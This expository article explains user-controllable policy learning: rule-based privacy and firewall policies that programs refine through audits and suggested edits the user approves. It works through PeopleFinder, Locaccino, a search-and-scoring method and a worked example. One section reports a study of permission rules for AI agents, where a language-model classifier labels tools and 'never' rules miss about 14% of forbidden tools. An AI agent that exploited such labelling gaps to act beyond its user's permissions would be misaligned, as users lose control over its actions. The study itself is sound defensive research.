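# Learning a shared rule-based policy with the user approving each change, compared with training on feedback once

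## Two ways for a system to learn from a person's feedback

Many programs follow rules to make decisions for people. A phone app decides who may see its owner's location, a firewall decides which traffic to let in, and an AI agent decides which steps it may take without asking. Most people find such rules hard to write, so designers have looked for ways for programs to learn them from feedback. The usual method is to collect people's judgements, fit a model to them and deploy it. A less common method keeps the rules readable and editable by the person. The program proposes small changes while it is in use, and each takes effect only if the person accepts it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described this approach in 2008 and named it user-controllable policy learning.

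Sadeh (2009), in the talk *User-Controllable Security & Privacy*, illustrated it with an invented user, Eric, whose location-sharing app has a rule that lets only his friends see where he is. One day Eric is late for a meeting. Bob, a colleague waiting for him, requests his location through the app, and the app denies the request. Eric later sees the denial and thinks it was wrong.

If the developer trains a model on feedback once, Eric's complaint becomes a single labelled example, in which the correct answer for this requester at this hour is "allow". The developer pools it with other examples, fits the model and installs it. Bob will probably get through next time. Steve, another colleague, whom Eric has turned away in the past, may also get through, and Eric will find out only if he comes across Steve's name in the log. Complaining about Steve then changes nothing until someone trains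 a new model.

With approval, the app responds to the same complaint by searching for a small edit to Eric's rule that would have let Bob in, such as adding colleagues to the people who can see him, and shows Eric the edit. In Sadeh's version, Eric suggests adding colleagues himself, the app reminds him that he once denied access to Steve, and he decides to let in only his superiors. Nothing in the story suggests that the app had any record of rank mattering to Eric. A learner with only Bob and Steve as examples could have distinguished them in many ways, and Eric supplied this distinction because he had a proposed rule to correct.

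### Policy, audit, suggested change, shared policy

A policy decides what a system does in each situation. Here it means a readable set of rules unless the text says otherwise. *User-controllable Learning Of Policies* (Sadeh-Koniecpol, Kelley and colleagues, 2010), a patent application from the same group, describes policies made of rules that pair conditions with actions. One example rule lets co-workers see the user's location on weekdays between nine and five, but only while the user is at the office. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and one applicable rule is enough to permit the disclosure.

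Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, use "policy" more broadly to mean any function from situations to actions. A policy in this sense may well be a neural network that nobody can read, but it can also be a set of rules that a person can inspect. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) uses the word in this broader sense.

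*User-Controllable Learning of Location Privacy Policies with Gaussian Mixture Models* (Cranshaw, Mugan and Sadeh, 2011) distinguishes two functions. One gives the decision the user wants in each situation, and the other gives the decision her stored policy produces. They differ because the rule language cannot express everything she wants, and spelling it all out is a burden. Policy accuracy is the share of decisions on which the two functions agree.

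An audit is a person's judgement of whether a past decision was right. It can be a yes or no, as in the Carnegie Mellon location app, or a score from 1 to 10, as in a firewall interface sketched in the patent application. Eric can audit the refusal of Bob without knowing which rule caused it, so auditing is easier than writing rules. Unless Eric changes his mind about Bob, his verdict also stays useful after the rule has changed, because it concerns Bob's request rather than the wording of the policy. People seem to want to be able to audit decisions. In a trial with 56 Facebook users that Sadeh described, one condition gave people a history of who had asked for their location and the other did not; 76.9% of those who had the history wanted to keep it, and 83.3% of those without it said they would like it.

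A shared policy is one stored set of rules that the person and the learning system both read and change, and that the program enforces. A suggested change is an edit to this policy that the system proposes and that takes effect only after the person accepts it.

### Once round the loop

A second example is a firewall whose user is an administrator. A packet arrives on port 80 from an outside subnet. The firewall applies the current policy, rejects the packet, and logs the event and the action. Later the administrator opens the log and scores the decision. If rejections of this kind get many low scores, the learning system generates variants of the current policy that each make a small edit. It ranks them by how well they fit the administrator's scores and how easy they are likely to be to understand, then shows the administrator the best few. The interface drawn by Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues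 shows three, the first of which would open port 80 to incoming traffic from that subnet.

The administrator can accept the suggestion, reject it, or change its terms before accepting it. The system adds an accepted edit to the policy, with an undo button beside it, and uses the revised policy for its next decision. The cycle of decide, log, audit, suggest, review, and update then repeats.

The administrator can edit the rules by hand at any time, without waiting for a suggestion, and the learning system then works from the edited version. The system may also collect feedback that the administrator doesn't knowingly give. It can treat an acceptance or a rejection as evidence of what the administrator wants, and it can draw weaker inferences from decisions the administrator never audited, since a lack of complaint is poor evidence of satisfaction. As long as the review step is in place and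 the administrator reads each suggestion before accepting it, a wrong inference produces a bad suggestion rather than a bad decision.

The patent application describes a system that changes its rules only with the user's explicit consent as one configuration, which implies that a designer could build the rest of the loop without that requirement. The program would still log decisions, gather audits and revise its rules, but the user would not have to approve each revision.

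### When feedback acts, and who authorises the change

Whether feedback keeps changing the system during use is therefore a separate question from whether anyone approves each change. People often confuse the two questions, perhaps because the familiar examples differ on both.

| | Nobody authorises individual changes | The person authorises each change |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback acts only before deployment** | A model that a developer fits once to past judgements and installs | A learned privacy profile that a new user reads and adopts before the app shares anything |
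| **Feedback acts throughout use** | A spam filter or film recommender that keeps retraining on its users' reactions | A location app that suggests edits to its user's rules |

In one-off training, a developer usually approves the release of the whole model, but the person whose location is at stake never sees the individual changes. With a shared policy, the person who authorises a change need not be an ordinary end user. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues also allow for administrators and for groups who vote on a suggestion.

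*User-Controllable Learning of Security and Privacy Policies*, a project abstract from the same line of research, describes clustering techniques that turn security and privacy preferences into learned privacy profiles, or "personas", that users can easily understand. A new user who reads a persona and chooses to adopt it has authorised a learned policy, even if the system learns nothing from her afterwards.

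Continual retraining without approval is much more common, and the model it updates can still be readable. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), for example, the learned preferences are plain sentences. A monitoring module checks the agent's performance in batches. When the failure rate rises far enough above its past level, the module can analyze the failures, query the user and rewrite a rule. "Always prioritize healthy options, when available" might become a rule that, for drinks, prefers something both healthy and cold. The new rules replace the old ones only if accuracy on the cases already processed does not fall.

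So the user answers questions, and a test determines whether an update is accepted. The test guards against updates that make things worse on known cases, but it offers less protection on cases that have not come up. A rewritten rule can pass because no processed case exposes its fault, even though the user might have seen the fault at a glance.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that fits more than one column of the table. It coordinates tasks such as scheduling speakers, and it displays its policies in a panel where the user can inspect, add, edit or delete them. When no policy covers a situation, the system adds the user's clarification to the policy set, where it persists. The system also learns silently from the user's corrections to its plans, actions and emails, so a user who reads every line in the panel could still miss part of what shapes its behaviour.

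When a system updates its policy silently, the person has trouble telling whether their feedback improved it. *Assessing Policy Updates* observes that research on reinforcement learning with human feedback focuses more on how agents learn from people than on this problem.

In the table, the approval loop and one-off training differ both in whether feedback keeps arriving and in who accepts the changes. If users of the loop end up with more accurate policies, the cause may be the continuing feedback, and a system that retrained every night without asking for approval might have done as well. To isolate the effect of approval, an experiment has to hold the flow of feedback fixed and vary only who accepts the changes.

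### PeopleFinder and the complaint against black boxes

The approval loop was a response to a practical failure. In 2006 and 2007, Sadeh's Mobile Commerce Lab at Carnegie Mellon tested PeopleFinder, an application for laptops and some mobile phones that let people share their location selectively with friends, family and colleagues. Sadeh, Hong and colleagues (2008) evaluated it in one laboratory study and three field studies.

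The 19 users in the laboratory study each judged 30 requests and spent an average of about seven minutes creating and maintaining their rules. In Sadeh (2008), *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Preferences in a Friend Finder Application*, accuracy correlated only slightly with the number of rules a person wrote or the time they spent on them. Sadeh took this as a sign that the problem was not a lack of effort. With 19 people, this evidence is suggestive at best. Someone with complicated preferences may need more rules and more time to reach the same accuracy as someone with simpler preferences, which would hide any benefit of extra effort.

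The field deployments provide stronger evidence. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues report more than 100 participants in trials lasting one to eight weeks. The policies people first wrote matched their wishes in about 60% of decisions. People then refined their rules by hand, generally in small steps, and accuracy levelled off at around 79%. These percentages give wrong disclosures and wrong refusals equal weight, although users are unlikely to find them equally bad. In a separate analysis of how expressive a location policy should be, the group assumed that a wrong disclosure is five times as bad as a wrong refusal.

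Sadeh reports in talks that, for the 12 most active users across three pilots with over 60 participants, user-defined rules reached 79% and machine learning reached 91%. This 79% is probably the same plateau, in which case it describes the most engaged users and may overstate how well the rest did. The group objected to conventional learners even though it already had evidence that one could beat its users by twelve percentage points.

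The objection was that learning is a "black box" technology and that users are unlikely to understand the policies they end up with, which Sadeh called a source of vulnerability in June 2008. A provisional patent filing from May had already used the name "User-Controllable Policy Learning", and the paper followed in October. In it, Kelley, Hankes Drielsma, Sadeh and Cranor (2008), *User-controllable learning of security and privacy policies*, accept that machine learning has successfully refined models of user preferences, for instance in recommender systems. They object that designers generally let the learner take over the entire policy, leaving the user few ways to manipulate it. They propose a policy that the user and system refine together, and report that accuracy rose from 60% to as high as 90%. Cranshaw and colleagues credit them with introducing the idea but point out that the evaluation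 relied on simulations.

The systems that Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues have in mind are spam filters and the recommenders at Amazon and Netflix. These take feedback from their users continually, so by the table above they are not cases of one-off training. But their users cannot see the underlying policy or change it directly. That matters most when a person's wishes change suddenly. Someone who goes on holiday may want quite different privacy rules for two weeks, and a system that learns only from audits will adapt slowly, one mistake at a time. A user who could edit the policy could change a single line before leaving. If a mistake discloses where someone is, a later correction does not undo the disclosure.

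## Writing the policy so that both the person and the system can edit it

A user who wants to change one line of her policy before a holiday needs a policy written in separate lines, and she needs to know what the change will do. A user who is asked to approve a change needs the same things. Suppose the app stored Eric's preferences as the weights of a neural network and asked him to accept new weights. He could click "accept", and the log would record his consent, but he couldn't tell whether Steve would now be able to see him. For his approval to mean anything, he has to be able to read the change and predict its effect on later decisions. The effect can be hard to predict even when the change is easy to read.

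The format must also let the learning system generate edits mechanically and check each edited policy against past decisions.

### Rules, events and audits

Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues give a formal model of such a policy in the patent on the method, US 8,423,483. They start from a set of restrictions, such as a time of day or the identity of the person asking, and a set of actions that the program can take. They then define:

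Rule = P(Restriction) × P(Action)

Policy = P(Rule)

P(S) is the power set of S, the set of all its subsets. A rule is a pair containing a set of restrictions and a set of actions, and a policy is a set of rules. A logical "and" joins the restrictions within a rule, and a logical "or" joins the rules.

The Evaluate function takes a policy and an event, such as an incoming request, and returns either the actions of a rule that applies or a "null action", meaning the program does nothing. The Audit function takes an event and the decision on it, and returns the person's judgement of that decision.

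Suppose Eric has the PeopleFinder rule about co-workers. In this notation it is:

({the requester is in Co-Workers; it is a weekday between 9 and 5; Eric is at his office}, {disclose})

If Bob asks at two on a Tuesday while Eric is at his desk, all three restrictions hold and Evaluate returns "disclose". If Bob asks at the same hour while Eric is at the dentist, the third restriction fails. Unless another rule applies, Evaluate returns the null action and the app withholds Eric's location. Later Eric sees the refusal in the log. PeopleFinder uses 0 for satisfied and 1 for dissatisfied, so if he thinks Bob should have been told his location, Audit returns 1 for this request and refusal.

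Because PeopleFinder can only disclose or withhold, that 1 also shows the learning system that disclosing would have been right. In an app with a third option, such as disclosing the city but not the street, the system couldn't infer this, because Eric's complaint wouldn't show how much he wanted Bob to see. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest extending the feedback in such cases so that the user can name the action he would have preferred.

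When every rule is a permission, the "and" and "or" structure also lets a reader predict the direction of an edit. Adding a rule can only let more requests through, and adding a restriction to a rule can only let fewer through. The size of the effect is harder to predict. If Eric deletes the condition about being at his office, the rule gets simpler, but his co-workers can now see where he is at any time between nine and five, including during lunch and medical appointments.

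PeopleFinder's users could ask which rule had allowed a disclosure, or why the app had denied a request. The policy's structure makes the first question easy to answer. The second is harder because a request is denied only when every rule fails, and each rule may fail on a different condition.

### Rules as boxes

Cranshaw and colleagues give a geometric version of the same model. They worked with Locaccino, a location-sharing app whose users draw rectangles on a map and choose the hours when a friend may see them there. Each request is a point in a three-dimensional space, given by the user's latitude, the user's longitude, and the hour of the week (0 to 168). Each rule is a box in that space with its sides parallel to the axes. The app discloses the location if the point lies inside any box and denies the request otherwise.

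Eric's office rule covers a small rectangle of the map. If hours are counted from midnight on Monday morning, the rule runs from hour 9 to 17 on Monday, 33 to 41 on Tuesday, and so on to Friday, so strictly it takes five boxes. A rule with hours but no place covers the whole map during those hours, and a rule with a place but no hours covers that place from hour 0 to 168. The requester's identity is not an axis, so Eric has one set of boxes for Bob and another for Steve.

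In this picture, many edits move a wall of a box. If Eric accepts a change that ends the rule at six instead of five, one wall of each box moves by an hour, and any newly allowed request falls in the added slices. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues describe a display that adds the user's judgements to a similar picture. A smiling face marks a request the user would grant, and a no-entry sign marks one he would refuse. The policy's errors are the faces outside the boxes and the no-entry signs inside them. Eric could use such a display to see how an edit would have changed past decisions. He would learn less from it about future decisions, particularly if an added slice has no marks, which means he has never judged a request of that kind.

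### What a readable rule language leaves out

Time conditions in Locaccino repeat every week, so a rule can't include a date. The user going on holiday can't write a rule that covers only her time away, so she has to edit her ordinary rules and remember to change them back. Eric's case is harder still, because there is no condition for being late for a meeting. His audit records that the refusal was wrong, but the learning system can only express the correction in terms of who asked, when, and where Eric was.

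A richer language would capture more of these wishes. Benisch, Kelley and Sadeh tracked the locations of 30 people for a week and asked them each day about sharing those locations with different groups. Most had relatively complex preferences, and more expressive privacy settings served them significantly better. But each kind of condition a designer adds gives people more to read in a suggested change, and they may still write a rule incorrectly even when the language can express what they want.

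Exceptions are awkward to write in a language whose rules can only grant access. To hide where he has lunch, Eric must split each daily box in two, which leaves him with ten boxes instead of five. To hide one building in the middle of a campus, he needs four rectangles to surround it. One rule denying access would handle either case. As Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) point out in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, policies can be shorter if rules can both grant and deny access, but then one rule can grant a request that another denies. The formal model in the patent avoids this problem by assuming that the rules never conflict.

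Systems that can't make this assumption need a method for choosing between conflicting rules. Reeder and colleagues list four common ones. The system can apply the more specific rule, for example one about a person over one about her group. It can always apply the rule that denies access. It can follow an order set by the policy's author, as firewalls usually do. It can also apply the most recent rule.

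How a system resolves conflicts between rules affects whether a readable edit does anything. In one study task, participants had to let a user called Jana read and write a file in a simulated Windows file system. Jana belonged to two groups. One rule allowed one of the groups to use the file, and another denied it to the other group. In Windows, the denial wins. Many participants added a rule that allowed access to Jana by name. The new rule was clear but had no effect, because the denial still overrode it. Many of them thought they had finished, since Windows hides the resulting permissions three mouse clicks away. To let Jana in, they had to delete the group's denial, which might open the file to other people, or remove her from the group, which might change her access to other files.

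In such a system, a person who accepted the suggestion "allow Jana to read and write this file" would have approved a change that does nothing. Similarly, the firewall administrator's rule opening port 80 to the outside subnet has no effect if a higher-ranked rule already rejects all traffic from that subnet.

Reeder and colleagues proposed that when two rules conflict, the more specific one should win, and that access should be denied if neither is more specific. They compared this method with the Windows one inside the same interface, a grid with people along the top, files down the side, and coloured squares showing the permissions in force. Clicking on Jana's red squares turned them green under the specificity method but left them red under the Windows method. In *More than skin deep* (2011), Reeder, Bauer and colleagues report that the choice of method significantly affected accuracy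 in five of the six tasks they gave to 54 participants, with accuracy rates differing by up to 78%. Participants did better with whichever method gave the intended answer by default, but no method can do that every time, because none has information about what the policy author intended. The specificity method did better in tasks where the policy author had to correct the result.

Even a policy made only of permissions becomes hard to predict as it grows, because rules overlap. The patent's simple example has ten contacts in four groups, and two contacts, Cindy and Heath, belong to more than one group. If the user deletes the rule for one of Cindy's groups, Cindy keeps whatever access her other groups give her. Rules can also build on one another. One rule might make the user's brother a family member, and another might let family members see the user's location. Deleting the first rule would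 stop the brother from seeing the location, even though that rule doesn't mention location. A careful reader could trace these effects among ten contacts, but few administrators would trace them through a firewall with hundreds of rules.

Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues measure a policy's complexity by counting its rules and the restrictions and actions in each. This is a reasonable proxy for reading effort, but it doesn't account for overlap, so two policies with the same count can differ a lot in how easily a reader can work out who gets access. Cranshaw and colleagues insist that a user must be able to understand the suggestions she receives, but they leave testing whether people find theirs usable to a later user study. In their evaluation, 11 users had 88 policies between them, one for each friend, so the average user would have had eight sets of boxes to keep in mind.

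### Rules in plain language

Conditions such as hours and map rectangles work well for a location app but less well for AI agents, because an agent may call hundreds of tools from many services, whose technical names often don't make clear what they do. A designer can instead let people write rules in everyday words, such as "never delete anything", but then something has to decide which tools delete things.

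In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system that gives this job to a language model. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of several categories of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, sends the model each tool's name, description and input format, and stores the labels the model returns. One tool can have several labels. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code looks up the user's rules for those labels and forwards the call, asks the user, or blocks it. If several rules match, the most restrictive one wins. If no rule matches, or if the model reports low confidence in its labels, the proxy asks the user.

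To test the labels, Yan chose 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled every tool and agreed closely. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model matched the full set of human action labels for 69.0% of the test tools. It matched the main action for 90.0%, a looser measure that ignores missing or extra secondary labels.

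Simpler methods did worse. A list of keywords matched the full set of labels for 43.3% of the 120 tools and the main action for 78.3%, compared with 72.5% and 90.0% for the language model. The model's figures may be slightly high because they include the 20 tools Yan used to refine its instructions. But a user could read and correct a list of keywords, whereas using the model to get better labels makes part of the policy impossible to inspect.

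Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about low-confidence labels reduced the misses to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were blocked or triggered an unnecessary prompt to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had been confident in those labels.

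These percentages come from a difficult set of tools, with more developer and database tools than many consumers would use, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. But the human labellers, like the model, saw only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so if a description was misleading, both could agree and be wrong about what the tool does. Yan did not test deliberately deceptive descriptions, and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

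When a user approves the rule "never delete anything", the policy also depends on the model's labels, which determine the tools the rule covers. She has seen only the rule's words. If the test rates held in practice, her agent could use about one in seven of the tools in a category she had forbidden, and the rule wouldn't show her which ones. Yan's experiment with participants used labels that researchers had checked, so its results don't include this source of error.

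The agent's permissions can also change without any edit to the user's rules, because they depend on how a classifier labels each tool. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools received the same labels every time. The proxy stores its labels, so a tool's label won't change from one call to the next. But if someone clears the stored labels or installs a newer model, the labels can change, and the user would receive no suggestion to accept or reject.

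Even if every label were correct, the policy could not express some of what users want, because its categories are broad. In the scenario Yan wrote for participants, booking a ride to the airport and buying a $25 lounge pass both count as spending money, but the user had asked only for the ride. "Allow" would let the agent buy both, and "never" would stop both. The classifier also labels each tool rather than each call, so a tool that can do both harmless and risky things is treated the same way every time.

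A designer could restore some of the lost predictability by making the labels part of the shared policy. The app would show which tools each rule covers, let the user correct the list, and ask for her approval before changing a label later. This would do for tools what the coloured squares did for file permissions. But the list could be long, since Yan's 538 tools came from just 36 servers. If the user approved hundreds of labels without reading them, she would have little more control than if she had never seen them.

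## Finding and ranking small changes to the rules

Even a short policy has thousands of possible edits, and a user will read perhaps three of them, so the learning system has to generate candidate edits and decide which are worth showing. *User-controllable learning of security and privacy policies* describes using neighbourhood search, a standard technique for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one. The program starts from the policy in force, generates neighbouring policies, which differ from it by one or a few simple edits, then scores them and keeps the best.

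The current policy may be one the user wrote, a default that came with the app, or an empty one. An empty policy refuses every request, so only adding rules can change its decisions.

### Generating the neighbours

In their patent, Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues build neighbours from the smallest parts of a policy. A restriction that lists three people has neighbours that list one person more or one fewer. A rule's neighbours come from changing one of its restrictions or actions in this way, removing one, or adding a new one. A policy's neighbours come from changing one rule, deleting one, or adding an empty rule with no restrictions or actions. The empty rule does nothing, so the program needs several more edits to make it useful, and their order matters. If the program adds the action "disclose" before any restrictions, the intermediate policy shows the user's location to everyone at all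 times.

For PeopleFinder they used a more practical list of edits, chosen to be easy for users to understand. In one edit, the program can:

- delete a rule, or add a rule that lets one person see the user's location during one time span on one day;
- move the start or end of a time span by up to an hour in either direction;
- add a day to a rule, or remove one;
- add a person to a group, or remove one.

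These edits can differ a lot in effect, even though they look equally small. Moving a time limit changes one rule, whereas adding Ann to the Co-Workers group changes what she can see under every rule that names the group. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues also describe edits that merge rules or split a group in two, but the results they report don't use them.

The program can't try every combination of edits because there are too many. Suppose a user has ten contacts and all times fall on the hour. A day then contains 300 possible time spans, so the program could add any of 10 × 7 × 300 = 21,000 rules in one edit. A computer could score that many policies fairly quickly, but there are more than 200 million pairs of such edits, and finer time steps would multiply both numbers.

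Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues therefore had the program generate a random sample of neighbours. They report that each neighbour was equally likely to be drawn, and that a more sophisticated version could favour some kinds of edit. If the draw was uniform over all single edits, almost the whole sample would have been new rules, because there are only about twenty ways to alter an existing rule and far more ways to add one. A particular small edit, such as ending a rule at six instead of five, would have appeared in only about one in twenty samples of 1,000. Perhaps the program chose the kind of edit first and the details afterwards, which would have made small edits much more likely to appear. A designer who copied the method would have to decide how to draw the sample, because that determines which suggestions users see.

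### Scoring them on past audits

The program can't find out how good a neighbour is by enforcing it for a week, since the user hasn't approved it. It can replay the log instead, working out what the neighbour would have done with each past request and comparing that with the user's audits. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues combine the result with three other considerations in one score, where lower is better:

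E(S, P′, R) = Σ<sub>P∈S</sub> [ γ · Σ<sub>r∈R</sub> Audit(r, Evaluate(P, r)) + ρ · Complex(P) + φ · Δ(P, P′) ] + Diversity(S)

P′ is the current policy, R is the history of requests with the user's feedback, and S is a set of policies the program might suggest. P stands for each policy in S in turn. The coefficients γ, ρ and φ set the weight of each kind of fault.

**Errors.** With PeopleFinder's audits of 0 and 1, the inner sum counts the past requests that P would get wrong. When P would have reversed the original decision, the program has to infer the user's view of a decision the app never made. This is easy in PeopleFinder, which has only two possible actions, but the firewall administrator's scores from 1 to 10 are harder to use. A score of 3 for rejecting a packet doesn't give the program a score for accepting it, so it must assume one. The designer must also reverse the scale, because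 the formula treats high numbers as dissatisfaction.

Complexity(P) penalises detailed policies to discourage the program from memorising the log. If only errors counted, the program could get a perfect score on past requests by writing one tiny rule for each request the user wanted to allow, such as Bob on Tuesday between two and three, or Ann on Saturday between ten and eleven. This policy would probably fail on the next request, a fault called overfitting. For PeopleFinder, Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues measured complexity by counting the rules and the groups, people and weekly time patterns in them. Short rules are also easier to audit and manage, and for this reason *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) lists concise output among the requirements for methods that derive access rules from logs.

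The **deviation** Δ(P, P′) measures how far the suggested policy is from the current one, and is zero when the two are the same. The simplest measure is the number of edits between them. Another is the number of decisions on which they differ.

The **diversity** term applies to the whole set of suggestions. Suppose Eric's co-workers asked for his location at 17:10, 17:20, 17:30 and 17:40, and the app wrongly refused them all because his rule ends at 17:00. Moving the end time to 17:45, 17:50 or 18:00 would correct all four refusals in one edit. These three edits would get the same score and could fill Eric's screen while giving him hardly any choice. One of Sadeh's slides shows a more useful set, with a change to an existing rule, a new group and a new rule.

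Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest measuring diversity by entropy, which is higher for more varied sets. But lower scores are better in their ranking, so adding entropy would favour sets of near-duplicates. Diversity(S) has to be lower for more varied sets, for example by using negative entropy. They also name a coefficient for this term, σ, but their formula omits it.

Because the formula adds up the scores of the policies in S, a longer list of suggestions will usually score worse than a shorter one, so the program can only compare sets of the same size. It would also need a shortcut for choosing a set, since 1,000 neighbours make about 166 million sets of three. For instance, it could choose the best suggestion first and then look for a good one that differs from it.

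### Eric's rule and three possible changes

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose Eric has a single rule, which shows his co-workers his location from 9 am to 5 pm, Monday to Friday, wherever he is. He has audited 20 decisions and marked six as wrong. Four were refusals between 5 and 6 pm, Monday to Thursday, one was a refusal to his co-worker Ann on a Saturday, and one was a disclosure at 4:30 pm on a Friday.

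The program considers three changes. Change A extends the rule to six o'clock on all five days, which corrects the four evening refusals. Change B adds a rule that lets Ann see Eric on Saturdays. Change C corrects everything by removing Friday from the original rule, extending that rule to six, adding a rule for co-workers on Fridays that ends at four, and adding the rule for Ann. Each of these counts as one edit, complexity is the number of rules, and γ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. The diversity term does not apply because the program is comparing single suggestions. Change A scores 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0.

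| | Errors in 20 audits | Rules | Edits | Score with φ = 0.5 | Score with φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A: extend to 18:00 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **3.0** | 2.75 |
| B: add a rule for Ann | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| C: correct everything | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | **2.5** |

With φ = 0.5, the program suggests A, which leaves two errors but requires three fewer edits and two fewer rules than C. If the designer halves φ, the program suggests C instead, which is more accurate but gives Eric more to read. A and C tie when φ is one third.

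Choosing φ therefore means assuming how many wrong decisions Eric would accept to avoid checking one more edit. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest using experiments with representative users, or the user's own past feedback, to estimate how much deviation people will tolerate. Either would be better than a guess, although someone who tolerates a four-edit change on a quiet afternoon may not tolerate it on the way to a meeting.

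When φ = 0.5, Change B scores the same as doing nothing, because the penalties for the added rule and the edit cancel the benefit of correcting one error. With these weights, a single complaint never justifies a new rule, so Ann has to be refused at least twice before the program has a reason to suggest one. This spares Eric frequent suggestions about one-off events, but the weights would be a poor choice for an app in which one wrong decision does serious harm.

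The example also counts all errors equally. With the five-to-one weighting that Sadeh's group used elsewhere for wrong disclosures, the Friday disclosure would count as five errors. A would score 7.0 and C would still score 3.5, so the program would suggest C even with φ = 0.5. A designer who worries about wrong disclosures should probably consider the weight of each kind of error before adjusting φ.

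Errors also count for more relative to the other penalties as the log grows, because the error term is a sum over the whole history and the penalties for complexity and deviation are not. Suppose Eric goes on to audit 40 decisions, with the same mix of errors. A now leaves four errors and scores 5.0. C still leaves none, so its score stays at 3.5 and it ranks first, even though Eric is no more tolerant of complicated changes than before. This is partly reasonable, because more evidence can justify a larger change. A designer who doesn't want this effect can divide the errors by the number of audits.

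A sum over the whole history also gives an old audit as much weight as a new one. If Eric changes teams and no longer wants his former colleagues to see him, the program won't suggest removing them until his new complaints outweigh months of approvals, though he can remove them by hand sooner.

The program can suggest change C only if it is allowed to combine four edits in one suggestion. If it can make only one edit at a time, it would have to suggest A first and work towards C from there, and it can get stuck before reaching C.

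### The simulation of 2008

Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method on simulated PeopleFinder users. This version showed one suggestion at a time, so diversity was irrelevant. It capped the number of edits the program could combine instead of explicitly penalizing deviation. The score therefore depended only on errors and complexity. The rules covered people and times but not places.

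The group based the simulation on logs from the field studies, using the complexity of people's first policies, the number of requests they received and how often they revised their rules. In the reported scenario, a user receives an average of five location requests a day, and audits and revises the policy every other day. At each revision, the program generates neighbours of the current policy, scores them on all the audits so far and applies the best one.

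Averaged over 50 runs, the policies initially made about 60% of decisions correctly, similar to policies that real users had written. Accuracy rose to about 80% after two weeks and about 90% after another two to three weeks. At one change every other day, the first two weeks would have included about seven changes, each adding roughly three percentage points. Progress then slowed, with the next seven to ten changes adding about ten points in total.

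The group also varied the search. Generating 1,000 neighbours each time was generally enough for fairly rapid improvement, and larger samples didn't help significantly. When the program could combine several edits, accuracy rose slightly faster, but the search took more computing. The group thought the combined suggestions were probably harder to understand, though the simulation couldn't measure this.

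The simulated user always accepted the top suggestion, so the experiment did not test what happens when people misunderstand, change or reject suggestions. In effect, it tested a program that updates its own rules every other day without anyone's approval, which is the arrangement user-controllable learning was supposed to replace. The results are evidence that a series of small edits, chosen using a modest number of audits, can turn a poor policy into a fairly good one, but they do not show what approval adds.

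Real users could raise or lower the 90% figure, and it is hard to guess which. A user who rejected helpful edits because they looked odd would improve the policy more slowly. But a user might also reject a wrong edit that fitted the log, or improve a mediocre suggestion, as Eric did when he let in only his superiors.

The simulated users may also have been easier to satisfy than real ones. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues don't explain in the patent how they generated the wishes they used to measure accuracy. If those wishes were themselves sets of rules about people and times, then a perfect policy existed and the program only had to find it. Real users have wishes that no such rule can express, like Eric's wish to be visible when he is late for a meeting. They also make mistakes when they audit, and change their minds.

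The group warn against strictly comparing their result with the 79% that PeopleFinder's users reached by hand, and conclude only that incremental learning can likely help users define more accurate policies. The 79% comes from real people who audited when they felt like it, whereas the incremental learning result comes from simulated users who kept to a schedule. The gap doesn't measure the value of auditing either, since Sadeh's slides say the 79% already includes the benefits of auditing.

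### Decisions that nobody audited

Change A has a flaw that its score doesn't reflect. It makes Eric visible until six on Fridays as well, and the log's only entry about his late Fridays is a complaint that the app disclosed his location at half past four. He probably doesn't want co-workers to find him at half past five either, but nobody has asked for his location at that hour, so there is no audit to count against the change. Extending the rule on Monday to Thursday only would have served him better, but it would have taken more edits and scored no better on errors.

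The score does not reflect any part of the policy without audits, and most of the policy has none. Five requests a day for two weeks is 70 requests. Ten contacts and 168 hours in a week give 1,680 combinations of person and hour, so the audits can cover at most about 4% of them. The program can still do well if requests cluster in the same few hours each week, because those are the decisions that count towards policy accuracy, but it will do badly when the user's routine changes.

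Researchers in policy mining, which derives a whole set of access rules from a log of past decisions, face a similar shortage. According to the survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), real logs contain about 10% of possible requests. Some experiments in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) used logs with barely 7%, and the rules learned from them still correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests, and in some cases 80%. For requests that the log represents poorly, an administrator has to review the policy and specify what it should do. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) similarly describes its algorithm's output as an imperfect reconstruction of the intended policy but a very useful starting point for administrators. A mined policy could serve as the first policy in force, which neighbourhood search would then refine.

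Sparse logs would be less of a problem if users audited a random selection of decisions. They are more likely to audit decisions that someone brings to their attention, and people complain about refusals. For example, Bob tells Eric when the app won't show him Eric's location, but he has no reason to mention it when the app wrongly does.

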